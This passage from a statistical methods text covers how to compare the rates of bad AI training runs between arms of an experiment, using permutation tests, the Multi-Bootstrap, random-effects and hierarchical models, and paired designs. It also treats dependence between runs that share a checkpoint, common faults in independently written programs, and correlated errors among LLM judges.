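1. Calculate a statistic for each arm, such as the mean or the share of bad runs, and take the difference.
2. Reassign the labels to the runs in every possible way, keeping the number of runs in each arm the same.
3. Recalculate the difference for each reassignment.
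4. Take as the $p$-value the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Two arms of 20 runs each allow about 138 billion reassignments, so a computer draws several thousand at random. The labels must be shuffled between whole runs, not between individual prompts or answers.

The test works with any statistic, including tail statistics. When the statistic is the share of bad runs, the test is the same as Fisher's exact test. With four bad runs in one group and none in the other, the two-sided $p$-value is 0.106.

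A statistic with more detail about the tail doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the investigator compares the worst run in each arm, which for 20 runs is also the usual estimate of CVaR at the 5% level. If the four worst of all 40 runs are untreated and the fifth worst is treated, the difference is at least as large as observed whenever a permutation puts those four in the same arm. The $p$-value is again 0.106, no matter how bad the four runs are. The permutation test remains valid for tail statistics, but it still can't reach significance here with fewer than five bad runs.

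When the runs come in matched pairs, the investigator swaps labels only within pairs, and each swap flips the sign of that pair's difference. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards. In one comparison, they trained a language model on prompts made of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a maths problem, using 32 seeds in each arm. Before training, the model solved 20.5% of real problems.

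| Result after training | With the instruction | Without it | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in accuracy (points) | −3.0 | −0.1 | 0.33 |
| Mean size of the change, up or down (points) | 12.6 | 1.1 | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Runs that gained more than 10 points | 4 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0.125 |
| Runs that ended at or below 5% accuracy | 8 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 0.008 |

Mao and colleagues used McNemar's test for the last two rows, which counts only the pairs whose two runs have different outcomes. The comparison of means found no significant effect, although a quarter of the runs with the instruction had collapsed. The strongest evidence is for the size of the change, which was larger with the instruction in all 32 pairs. The evidence for collapsed runs is weaker, because correcting for the 15 tests in this group raises the $p$-value to 0.10. They also chose these analyses after seeing the results.

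A significant permutation test shows that the labels matter, but not necessarily that the chosen statistic has changed. Mao and colleagues point out that equal means are not enough for the paired test to be valid. The two runs in a pair must be interchangeable, or the differences must be symmetric around zero. Rare bad runs can make the differences highly asymmetric. Suppose an intervention lowers the failure rate by one point in 95% of pairs and raises it by 19 points in the other 5%, so the mean effect is zero. In 36% of experiments with 20 pairs, all 20 differences favour the intervention, and the test gives $p$ = 0.000002. The intervention does have an effect, but it does not lower the average failure rate.

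### Resampling runs and test examples together

A permutation test of this kind takes the test prompts as fixed, so its result applies only to those prompts. Sellam and colleagues developed the *Multi-Bootstrap* for claims about both new runs and new test examples. It starts from a grid of results with one row for each example and one column for each run:

1. Draw as many runs as the experiment has, with replacement.
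2. Draw as many examples as the test has, also with replacement, and use the same ones for every run.
3. Average the results over the drawn runs and examples.
4. Repeat this many times, and use the spread of the averages to estimate the error of the original average.

To compare two arms, the investigator uses the same resampled examples for both. If each treated model started from an untreated one, the investigator also uses the same resampled runs for both arms, which keeps each pair together. Otherwise, the investigator resamples the runs separately for each arm. The one-sided $p$-value is the share of resamples in which the difference between arms has the opposite sign to the observed difference.

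Sellam and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the right distribution for the error of an average when there are many runs and many examples. Their proof splits the error into a part from the runs and a part from the examples. With $n$ runs that all answer the same $m$ examples, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{m}.$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance across runs of a run's average score over all possible examples, and $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance across examples of an example's average score over all possible runs. Adding runs does not reduce the second term, because every run answers the same examples.

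The example measures gender bias in *coreference*, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences mention 60 occupations, and the bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between how the system favours male or female pronouns and the actual share of men and women in the occupation. Sellam and colleagues intervened by pretraining each BERT copy for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. They then trained five small coreference classifiers on top of every treated and untreated copy.

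The untreated scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, and the treated scores from 0.0 to 0.4. Although these ranges overlap, the effect was clear in the paired analysis because most copies improved. The average score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 ($p$ = 0.001), while the coreference system's accuracy hardly changed.

Little of the spread came from the small classifiers. The BERT copies' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11. Regrouping the classifiers at random, as if the pretraining seed did not matter, reduced the standard deviation of the group averages to 0.05. Training many classifiers on one copy of BERT would therefore have missed most of the variation.

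A further comparison shows why both resampling steps matter. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, and these had an average bias score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that had received it only at the end. These models had no partners, so the analysis was unpaired:

| What the bootstrap resampled | $p$ |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
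| Both runs and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the runs would have suggested that training from scratch was better. That may be true for these 60 occupations, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it is true for others.

The Multi-Bootstrap is less trustworthy with few runs. Sellam and colleagues also used it to compare one million pretraining steps with two million on only five pairs of runs, and found that accuracy on a sentence-reasoning task rose by 0.7 points ($p$ < 0.001). A one-sided sign-flip test on five differences cannot give a $p$-value below 0.031. The bootstrap can give one near zero because, if all five runs improve, every resample of those runs improves too.

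The method fails for tail statistics. The theorem requires an average over both runs and examples. The share of bad runs is an average over runs but not over examples, because the investigator classifies each run by combining its results and comparing them with a threshold. If four untreated runs and no treated runs are bad, no resample can contain a bad treated run, so the difference never changes sign and the $p$-value is zero. Counting ties against the intervention raises the $p$-value to only about 0.012, the chance that a resample of the untreated arm omits all four bad runs. The one-sided exact test gives 0.053.

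Resampling the examples also exaggerates the worst run. Suppose 20 runs each have a true failure rate of 5%, fail independently of one another, and answer the same 200 prompts. The highest measured rate averages about 8% because of evaluation noise. Resampling the prompts adds similar noise again, so the highest rate in a resample averages about 9%. An investigator comparing bad runs should use the exact test on counts or a model that separates evaluation noise from real differences.

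### Splitting the variance into its sources

A *crossed random-effects model* estimates how much each source of chance contributes to the results. Reveron-Fonseca used one in the grid experiment, which compared agents with and without a memory on the same 30 seeds. Let $y_{smr}$ be the outcome when the agent from seed $s$ plays map $m$ for the $r$-th time, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. For each kind of agent, the model is

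$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr}.$$

Here $a_s$ is one seed's general advantage or disadvantage, and $b_m$ is how easy one map is for all seeds. The term $(ab)_{sm}$ accounts for a particular agent doing unusually well or badly on a particular map, and $e_{smr}$ is the luck of a single attempt. "Crossed" means that every agent plays every map.

Repeated attempts make it possible to separate $e_{smr}$ from $(ab)_{sm}$. With $M$ maps and $R$ attempts at each, the estimates are

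$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} = MS_E, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed×map}} = \frac{MS_{SM} - MS_E}{R}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} = \frac{MS_S - MS_{SM}}{MR}.$$

Each $MS$ is a mean square, a standard measure of variation. $MS_E$ measures variation between repeated attempts, $MS_S$ between seeds, and $MS_{SM}$ between combinations of seed and map. Each subtraction removes the variation that the finer sources would produce on their own. For the agents without a memory, the results were:

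| Source | Variance for one attempt | Standard deviation (points) | Contribution to the variance of a score on 64 shared maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 5.7 | 0.0032 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 30 | none, since all agents play the same maps |
| Seed and map together | 0.0184 | 14 | 0.0003 |
| Luck of the attempt | 0.1313 | 36 | 0.0021 |

Averaging a score over 64 maps shrinks every source of variation except the seed, so the seed becomes the largest source even though it is the smallest in a single attempt. If the claim is about new maps, variation between maps alone gives the average success rate a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, no matter how many runs there are.

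The agents with a memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and those without one 58.9%. The agents with a memory did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other, so seed noise could not explain the gap. But the two groups differed in more than memory. The agents with a memory had almost four times as many weights and could also count the steps in an episode. Counting steps mattered because episodes had a time limit and the reward shrank with time.

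In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free agent of equal size the number of steps elapsed. Over 20 seeds, it succeeded on 91.7% of attempts on new maps, compared with 95.0% for the agent with a memory. An ensemble can therefore show that a change to the recipe has a real effect without showing which part caused it. A safety intervention that adds new data and extra training steps needs a control arm with the extra steps alone.

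The random-effects model estimates only variances, so extending it to the tail requires assuming a shape for the tail. If the true success rates of the memory-free agents follow a bell curve with a mean of 58.7% and a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the worst 1% of seeds score below about 45%. With only thirty seeds, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 3.5 to 7.3 points, so even if the bell curve is right, that cutoff could be anywhere from 51% down to 42%.

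The variance components still help in an experiment on bad runs because they let the investigator remove evaluation noise before comparing the arms' spreads. The investigator has to estimate them separately in each arm, because a single estimate for both would assume that the intervention doesn't change the spread.

### Modelling changes in both the mean and the spread

An intervention can lower the typical failure rate and also make runs more or less alike. A *hierarchical model* can estimate both changes together. It extends the logit-normal model for one recipe, which the investigator can use here in place of the beta-binomial model. Let $T_i$ be 1 for treated runs and 0 for the others. If run $i$ fails on $x_i$ of $m$ fresh prompts, then

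$$x_i \sim \text{Binomial}(m, p_i), \qquad \text{logit}(p_i) \sim \text{Normal}(\theta + \delta T_i,\ \tau_i^2), \qquad \ln \tau_i = \ln \tau_0 + \gamma T_i.$$

The parameter $\delta$ shifts the typical run, and $\gamma$ changes the spread between runs. A negative $\gamma$ means that treated runs are more alike than untreated runs. The binomial part accounts for evaluation noise, so short tests do not make the spread look too wide.

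In a Bayesian analysis, the investigator first gives each parameter a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, the corresponding distribution afterwards. A computer draws several thousand sets of parameter values from the posterior. For each set, the share of runs with a failure rate above $t$ is

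$$\beta_T(t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\text{logit}(t) - \theta - \delta T}{\tau_T}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$, and $\tau_T$ is the spread in the arm concerned. The values of $\beta_1 - \beta_0$ across all the draws show how large the effect on bad runs might be.

The table uses the curve fitted earlier to ten runs, with $\theta = -4.25$ and $\tau_0 = 0.87$, and counts a run as bad if it fails on more than 10% of prompts:

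| | Failure rate of the median run | Spread $\tau$ | Share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.4% | 0.87 | 0.9% |
| Lower rates, same spread | 0.9% | 0.87 | 0.17% |
| Same median, narrower spread | 1.4% | 0.60 | 0.03% |
| Lower median, wider spread | 0.9% | 1.20 | 1.7% |

In the last row, the typical run improves by more than a third, but bad runs become almost twice as common. A model that allowed only $\delta$ to change could not represent this result.

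Small experiments give imprecise estimates of $\gamma$. With ten runs per arm and negligible evaluation noise, the ratio of the two spreads is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. Multiplying the original spread by 1.9 raises the share of bad runs from 0.9% to 11%, and dividing by 1.9 lowers it to less than one in 100,000. A prior for $\gamma$ centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 would shrink the estimate of $\gamma$ by about 30%. This makes extreme estimates less likely, but the result then depends partly on a judgement the investigator made beforehand.

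When bad runs form a separate cluster, the model includes the share of runs that are bad in the untreated arm, $\pi_0$, and in the treated arm, $\pi_1$, as well as a typical failure rate for each cluster. If it is clear which runs are bad, the shares can be estimated from the counts. With a uniform prior on each share, four bad runs among 20 untreated and none among 20 treated give a 2.4% probability that the intervention makes bad runs more common. Priors with a mean of 10% or 1% give 2.6% and 3.0%, so the choice of prior hardly affects the conclusion about the effect's direction in this example.

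The estimated size of a rare tail depends much more on the prior. For the treated arm, which had no bad runs in 20, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 13% for the share of bad runs. A Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, gives 2.5%. But that prior already had an upper limit of 3.0% before any training, so nearly all of the apparent precision came from the prior. Reporting the limit before and after the experiment, or under several priors, shows how much the runs contributed.

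### Paired designs

In a paired design, each treated run has an untreated partner with the same seed or starting checkpoint. If both arms have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and partners have correlation $r$, the average difference over $n$ pairs has variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}.$$

Without pairing, the variance is $2\sigma^2/n$, so matching reduces the number of runs by the factor $1 - r$. The table gives the number of pairs needed to detect a ten-point change in the Countdown admission rate with 80% power:

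| Correlation between partners | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 65 |
| 0 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 6 |

Pairing helps only if the outcomes of matched runs are correlated enough to offset the paired test's higher threshold for significance. With five runs per arm, a paired $t$-test requires a difference of 2.78 standard errors, while an unpaired test requires 2.31. The correlation therefore has to exceed about 0.3 before pairing narrows the confidence interval. With 20 pairs, a correlation of 0.07 is enough.

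Sharing a seed does not guarantee that two runs' scores are correlated. In Reveron-Fonseca's first experiment, the scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points in the two arms, so the differences between paired runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points if the pairs were uncorrelated. The published interval for the average gap, 20.8 to 29.5 points, implies a standard deviation of about 12.2. The correlation was therefore close to zero, and 30 unpaired runs in each arm would have been about as informative. One likely reason is that the two kinds of agent had different numbers of weights, so the same seed could not give them the same initial weights.

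Matching runs more closely can remove more of the random variation between them. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues compared how two saved checkpoints of one language model respond to reinforcement learning with random rewards. In each of 16 pairs of runs, both checkpoints trained on the same stored answers with the same rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When the later checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. Different training answers or rewards could not explain these gaps. But a model in reinforcement learning normally learns from its own answers, so this control also changed what the experiment measured.

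Starting every pair from one shared checkpoint narrows the question in a similar way. Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of the intervention's true effect between checkpoints, and let $s$ be the standard deviation between runs that start from the same checkpoint. Suppose that partners are otherwise unrelated. As an estimate of the average effect over all checkpoints, the mean of $n$ differences has variance

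$$\frac{\omega^2 + 2s^2}{n} \quad \text{(a new checkpoint for each pair)}, \qquad \omega^2 + \frac{2s^2}{n} \quad \text{(one checkpoint for all pairs)}.$$

If $\omega$ and $s$ are both 5 points, 20 pairs from 20 checkpoints give a standard error of 1.9 points. With 20 pairs from one checkpoint, the standard error calculated from the differences is 1.6 points, which is correct for the intervention's effect on that checkpoint. For its average effect across checkpoints produced by the same recipe, the true standard error is 5.2 points. Sellam and colleagues avoided this problem by applying their intervention to 25 separately pretrained models. The 20 main Countdown runs of Feng and colleagues all started from one fine-tuned model, so testing an intervention in that setting would estimate its effect on that model only.

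Pairing helps less with rare bad runs. Suppose an intervention cuts their share from 10% to 2%. Without pairing, detecting this takes about 135 runs per arm. Even if every bad treated run is paired with a bad untreated run, it still takes about 90 pairs. Pairing cannot remove most of the uncertainty, because it comes from how many bad runs happen to appear in the untreated arm.

The paired differences can also misrepresent the tail. Suppose an intervention leaves the share of bad runs at 10% but changes which seeds produce them. If bad runs in the two arms are unrelated, 9% of pairs show a large improvement and another 9% a large deterioration, even though a new run is no more likely to be bad than before. To measure a change in the tail, the investigator has to calculate the tail statistic within each arm and then compare the arms, using the pairs only to estimate the uncertainty.

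## When are training runs not independent?

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent, meaning that for a given recipe, one run's result gives no information about another's. Runs are independent if each one repeats the whole recipe with a fresh seed, because a run's failure rate then depends only on the recipe and that run's own random draws. If a share $\beta$ of runs is bad, the probability that $k$ independent runs are all bad is $\beta^k$.

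Many experiments repeat only part of training. Ten models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have separate random draws for fine-tuning but share every draw from pretraining. If pretraining happened to go badly, all ten may be worse than usual, and the spread among them will not show it.

### Runs with a common ancestor

Suppose several runs start from the same checkpoint. Part of the variance in their failure rates comes from the checkpoint, $\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}$, and part from what happens afterwards, $\sigma^2_{\text{own}}$. The *intraclass correlation* is the shared part as a fraction of the total:

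$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \sigma^2_{\text{own}}}.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance, the mean of $n$ runs from one checkpoint has variance $\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$. More runs shrink only the second term. The *effective number of runs* is the number of independent runs whose mean would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

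It equals $n$ when $\rho$ is 0 and 1 when $\rho$ is 1. However many runs the experimenter adds, it never exceeds $1/\rho$.

Chang and colleagues measured how much language models inherit from a shared pretraining run. They started with 75 pretrained base models of a billion weights each, made from 25 collections of pretraining text with three pretraining seeds for each collection. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 answers from each of these models to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

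For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between these rates across prompts, corrected for the noise from using only 20 answers:

| What the two models share | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

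The second row comes from a smaller experiment on one collection of text. In all 25 collections, two models from the same pretraining run were more alike than two from separate runs on the same data. The gap was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and replacing the safety training data hardly changed it.

A correlation of 0.811 does not mean that separate pretraining runs are dependent. Some prompts are hard for every model and others are easy, so even unrelated models agree to a large extent about which is which. The intraclass correlation concerns how often each model fails overall. For that, Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance among the 150 models to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. Among models with the same data, the intraclass correlation for a shared base model is therefore

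$$\rho = \frac{32}{32 + 19} \approx 0.63.$$

Ten post-trainings of one base model count as $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.63) \approx 1.5$ independent runs, and a thousand would count as 1.6, whereas ten base models with one post-training each count as ten. The published intervals for the two shares are wide, from 16% to 59% for the pretraining run and from 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. Combining their extremes puts $\rho$ between 0.30 and 0.84, so the ten post-trainings could count as 1.2 to 2.7 independent runs.

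When estimated from a single model, the average failure rate for that model's pretraining data had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. With three base models, each post-trained once, the standard error fell to 1.99 points, as expected for three independent observations. It would fall to about 1.1 points with ten such base models, but only to about 2.8 points with ten post-trainings of one base model.

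These errors are large enough to change a ranking, because the averages for the 25 data sets had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two data sets using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons reversed the order they found using all six models per data set.

Treating related runs as independent also produces false positives. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and an experimenter applies it to ten post-trained copies of one base model and compares them with ten untreated copies of another. With the standard deviations that Chang and colleagues estimated (2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds), a $t$-test at the 5% level that treats all 20 models as independent would find a significant effect about 60% of the time. Using the same base model in both groups removes this error, but the result then applies only to that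 base model.

Testing the shared checkpoint may not reveal what the models trained from it will inherit. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the final portion of their training text. After supervised fine-tuning, a branch that had ended on safety-related text refused harmful requests no more often than one that had ended on ordinary web text. Both branches then went through identical preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and the safety branch lost less of its tendency to refuse.

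If nobody recorded which base model each run came from, it may be possible to infer this from the models' answers. Chang and colleagues matched each model to the one with the most similar failures across prompts, and this identified the right pretraining run among 75 every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, it did so 98% of the time. They tested this only on models with the same kind of post-training.

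### Repeating a seed

As the Countdown experiments showed, two runs with the same seed can differ because of rounding. A computer rounds the result of every sum, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists other causes, including software that automatically chooses among several algorithms for the same operation. It also cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different trained model.

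Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how this sensitivity changes during training. They copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly, removed all other randomness, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. They then averaged the weights of the two finished networks in various proportions. If the averaged networks performed worse than the originals, the two networks had settled on different solutions.

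For image classifiers, altering one weight at the start of training was enough to make otherwise identical copies of a network diverge. Small changes had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to have any effect. Fine-tuning a pretrained network was usually more stable than training from scratch, although on some tasks longer pretraining made language models less stable.

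Rounding differences early in pretraining should therefore be enough to create a new run. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of their base models twice more from its original seed, with identical initial weights but on different hardware. After post-training, models from these three runs had a correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for models pretrained on the same text with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Sharing only the initial weights or only the order of the data had no detectable effect. The evidence comes from a single base model, but it suggests that repeating a seed on different hardware gives almost as much new information as using a new seed.

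Repeating a training run on the same machine and software can produce an exact copy of it, which adds no information. An investigator can check for this by comparing the final weights.

Runs can lose what they have in common during later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a small difference between runs can grow because it changes the answers that each model later trains on. When Feng and colleagues restarted training from one saved state, the runs ended far apart. Researchers therefore have to measure the intraclass correlation for a shared checkpoint on the behaviour and training method in question.

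### Independent programs with the same faults

Software engineers met a related problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the majority decides the output. Engineers calculated its reliability by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence system, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million test cases, and 23 of them were correct on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed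 together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict from their individual failure rates, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

The students had made the same mistakes separately. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked one of these cases. Knight and Leveson caution that the result might not extend to other programs and does not show that N-version programming is useless.

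Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how separately written programs could fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programs that people might write that fail on input $x$. If two programs come from this population at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

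The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. If each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and 60% under the other, and the conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time overall. But the two coins come up tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected under independence.

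The difference grows when a calculation multiplies many small probabilities. In one of their invented examples, a program fails on one input in 5,000 on average. If the versions fail independently, five are enough for a majority to fail on fewer than one input in a billion. Reaching that rate takes 17 versions if some inputs are harder than others, as the example assumes.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with programs written by AI. The 48 accepted programs were produced with various models and tools in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometric error. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on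 exactly the same cases.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting could correct a fault in one program but not a fault that two of the three shared.

### Why a common cause matters more for the tail

The same reasoning applies to bad training runs if a shared component, such as a checkpoint, takes the place of the input. Let $\theta$ now be the probability that a run is bad given the component it starts from, so that the overall share of bad runs is $\beta = E[\theta]$. The probability that $k$ runs with the same component are all bad is

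$$E[\theta^k] \ge \beta^k.$$

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) derives this inequality for the errors of models that share a pretrained network, and notes that repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot fix a blind spot that comes from pretraining.

In each row below, 10% of runs are bad on average, so the expected number among ten is always one:

| How ten runs arise | Chance that none is bad | Chance that all ten are bad |
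|---|---|---|
| Independent full runs | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One checkpoint, where 20% of checkpoints make half of their runs bad | 80% | 1 in 5,000 |
| One checkpoint, where 10% of checkpoints make all of their runs bad | 90% | 10% |

If ten independent runs are all clean, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of bad runs is 26%. In the last row, the ten clean runs all come from one checkpoint, so they show only that this checkpoint is good. They are equivalent to one clean run, for which the upper limit is 95%.

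The intraclass correlation for failure rates can hide this problem. Suppose runs normally fail on about 20% of prompts, but one checkpoint in a hundred has a fault that raises the rate to about 40% in every run that starts from it. Runs from the same checkpoint otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Because the fault is so rare, it accounts for only a fifth of the variance. This gives $\rho = 0.20$, so ten runs from one checkpoint estimate the mean about as precisely as 3.6 independent runs.

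If we now count a run as bad when it fails on more than 35% of prompts, almost every bad run comes from a faulty checkpoint. The intraclass correlation for whether a run is bad, $\text{Var}(\theta)/\beta(1-\beta)$, is about 0.88, so the ten runs give only as much information about the share of bad runs as 1.1 independent runs would.

Not every shared influence acts this way. If failure rates follow a bell curve with $\rho = 0.63$ and the worst 10% of runs count as bad, the correlation between runs in whether they are bad is only about 0.35. Ten runs from one checkpoint then give about as much information as 2.4 independent runs for estimating how often runs are bad, compared with 1.5 for estimating the mean failure rate. Shared causes are most dangerous when they are rare and have large effects, but these contribute little to an estimate of $\rho$ from a small experiment.

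A fault in the training data can make every run bad, even if each one is pretrained from scratch, as in the structural failures that D'Amour and colleagues describe. The runs are still independent given the training recipe, but the recipe's rate of bad runs is 100%. Testing more than one run does not help find such a fault, because a test that can detect it will do so in the first run.

### Shared tests and judges

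The models from all the runs in an experiment usually answer the same prompts, and often one language model judges all the answers. The judge's errors then recur in every run, so training more runs does not average them out. The main judge that Chang and colleagues used often failed to recognise refusals. Based on its labels, the models' average rate of compliance with adversarial prompts was 52.8%, but a human audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%.

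A comparison between two arms removes only part of such an error. If a judge correctly identifies every answer that complies but misses a share $f$ of refusals, a model with true failure rate $p$ receives the score

$$p + f(1-p).$$

The measured difference between two arms is then the true difference multiplied by $1-f$. If missed refusals were the only error in this case, $f$ would be about 0.35, and the judge would understate every difference by about a third. An intervention that changes how models phrase refusals can also change $f$. The measured difference could then be far too large or have the wrong sign, and this error would recur in every run.

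Shared judging errors can also make runs look more alike than they are. For four of Chang and colleagues' models, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.203 using the judge's labels but by 0.156 using human labels.

Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) formed ten judges from five open models, each with two styles of prompt, and asked them which of two answers was better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

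Changing only the training seed did little to make judges' errors independent. Two judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, and adding the second one raised the effective number of judges by 0.11. Treating each vote as a separate observation was also pseudoreplication. In one category of test, it produced a significant difference in 79% of simulated comparisons, compared with 52% when each test item counted once.

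Shared errors do the most damage when many judges agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on classifying the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but people disagreed about many items, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable readings.

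The judge can also share errors with the models it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. A model acting as judge therefore accepted wrong answers it would have given itself, which raised the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. In a safety experiment, a judge with the same ancestor as the tested models could miss the failures it shares with them.

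### Tuning, discarding and restarting

Developers usually choose the hyperparameters once, using a few early runs, and keep them for all later seeds. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeated the search for good hyperparameters 20 times on five tasks while keeping the training seeds fixed. The results varied about as much as they did when only the initial weights changed.

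If these were the only two sources of variance, runs with the same tuned hyperparameters would have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, and 20 seeds would give only as much information as 1.9 independent runs. This applies to claims about the whole procedure, including the tuning, but the 20 runs are still independent for claims about one fixed set of hyperparameters. A developer who adopts a published intervention will probably retune it, and so needs a claim about the whole procedure.

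Reusing the tuning runs in the final comparison biases the result in favor of the chosen setting, a problem known as the winner's curse. Suppose an experimenter tries ten equally good settings of an intervention on three seeds each. If the scores vary as much as the Countdown admission rate, which has a standard deviation of 18.5 points, the best setting will score about 16 points above the true average by luck. If the untreated arm was not tuned in the same way, this would look like an effect of the intervention. Testing the chosen setting on fresh seeds removes the bias.

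Discarding runs has a similar effect. If an experimenter trains 20 runs and reports only the best ten, the reported spread will be about 60% of the true value, assuming a bell curve, and any failures among the other ten will go unreported. Even a reasonable quality check changes what the failure rate measures. If 10% of runs are bad and the check catches nine in ten of them, only 1.1% of the accepted runs are bad, and that rate reflects both the recipe and the check. If only the treated runs were checked, a useless intervention would appear to cut the rate of bad runs from 10% to 1.1%.

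Checks can also miss faults that runs share. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a single set might have removed some common faults from every program. They suggest that common faults may be harder to find by testing than faults that occur in only one program. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 21 of 69 attempts failed the initial check, and the failure statistics describe only the 48 that passed.

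If a run begins to go wrong, a developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with new random draws. Two continuations from the same checkpoint are not independent, because they share all the training before it. If the developer keeps only the better one, the final models are also no longer a random sample of what the recipe produces. Including the restart rule in the recipe, and applying it in both arms, solves this selection problem but does not make the continuations independent.

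### Other recipes and other scales

Independent runs of one recipe still share the recipe. For a claim about recipes in general, their common data and settings are another source of correlation. The shares that Chang and colleagues estimated give a rough idea of its size:

| Ten models | Effective number for one data set | Effective number across data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten post-trainings of one base model | 1.5 | 1.2 |
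| Five base models, two post-trainings each | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Ten base models, one post-training each | 10 | 1.8 |
| Ten data sets, one model each | 1 | 10 |

These figures measure how often models fail, not how much an intervention helps. An intervention could work equally well on recipes with very different failure rates, or work on only one of two recipes with the same rate. Distinguishing these cases requires runs of more than one recipe.

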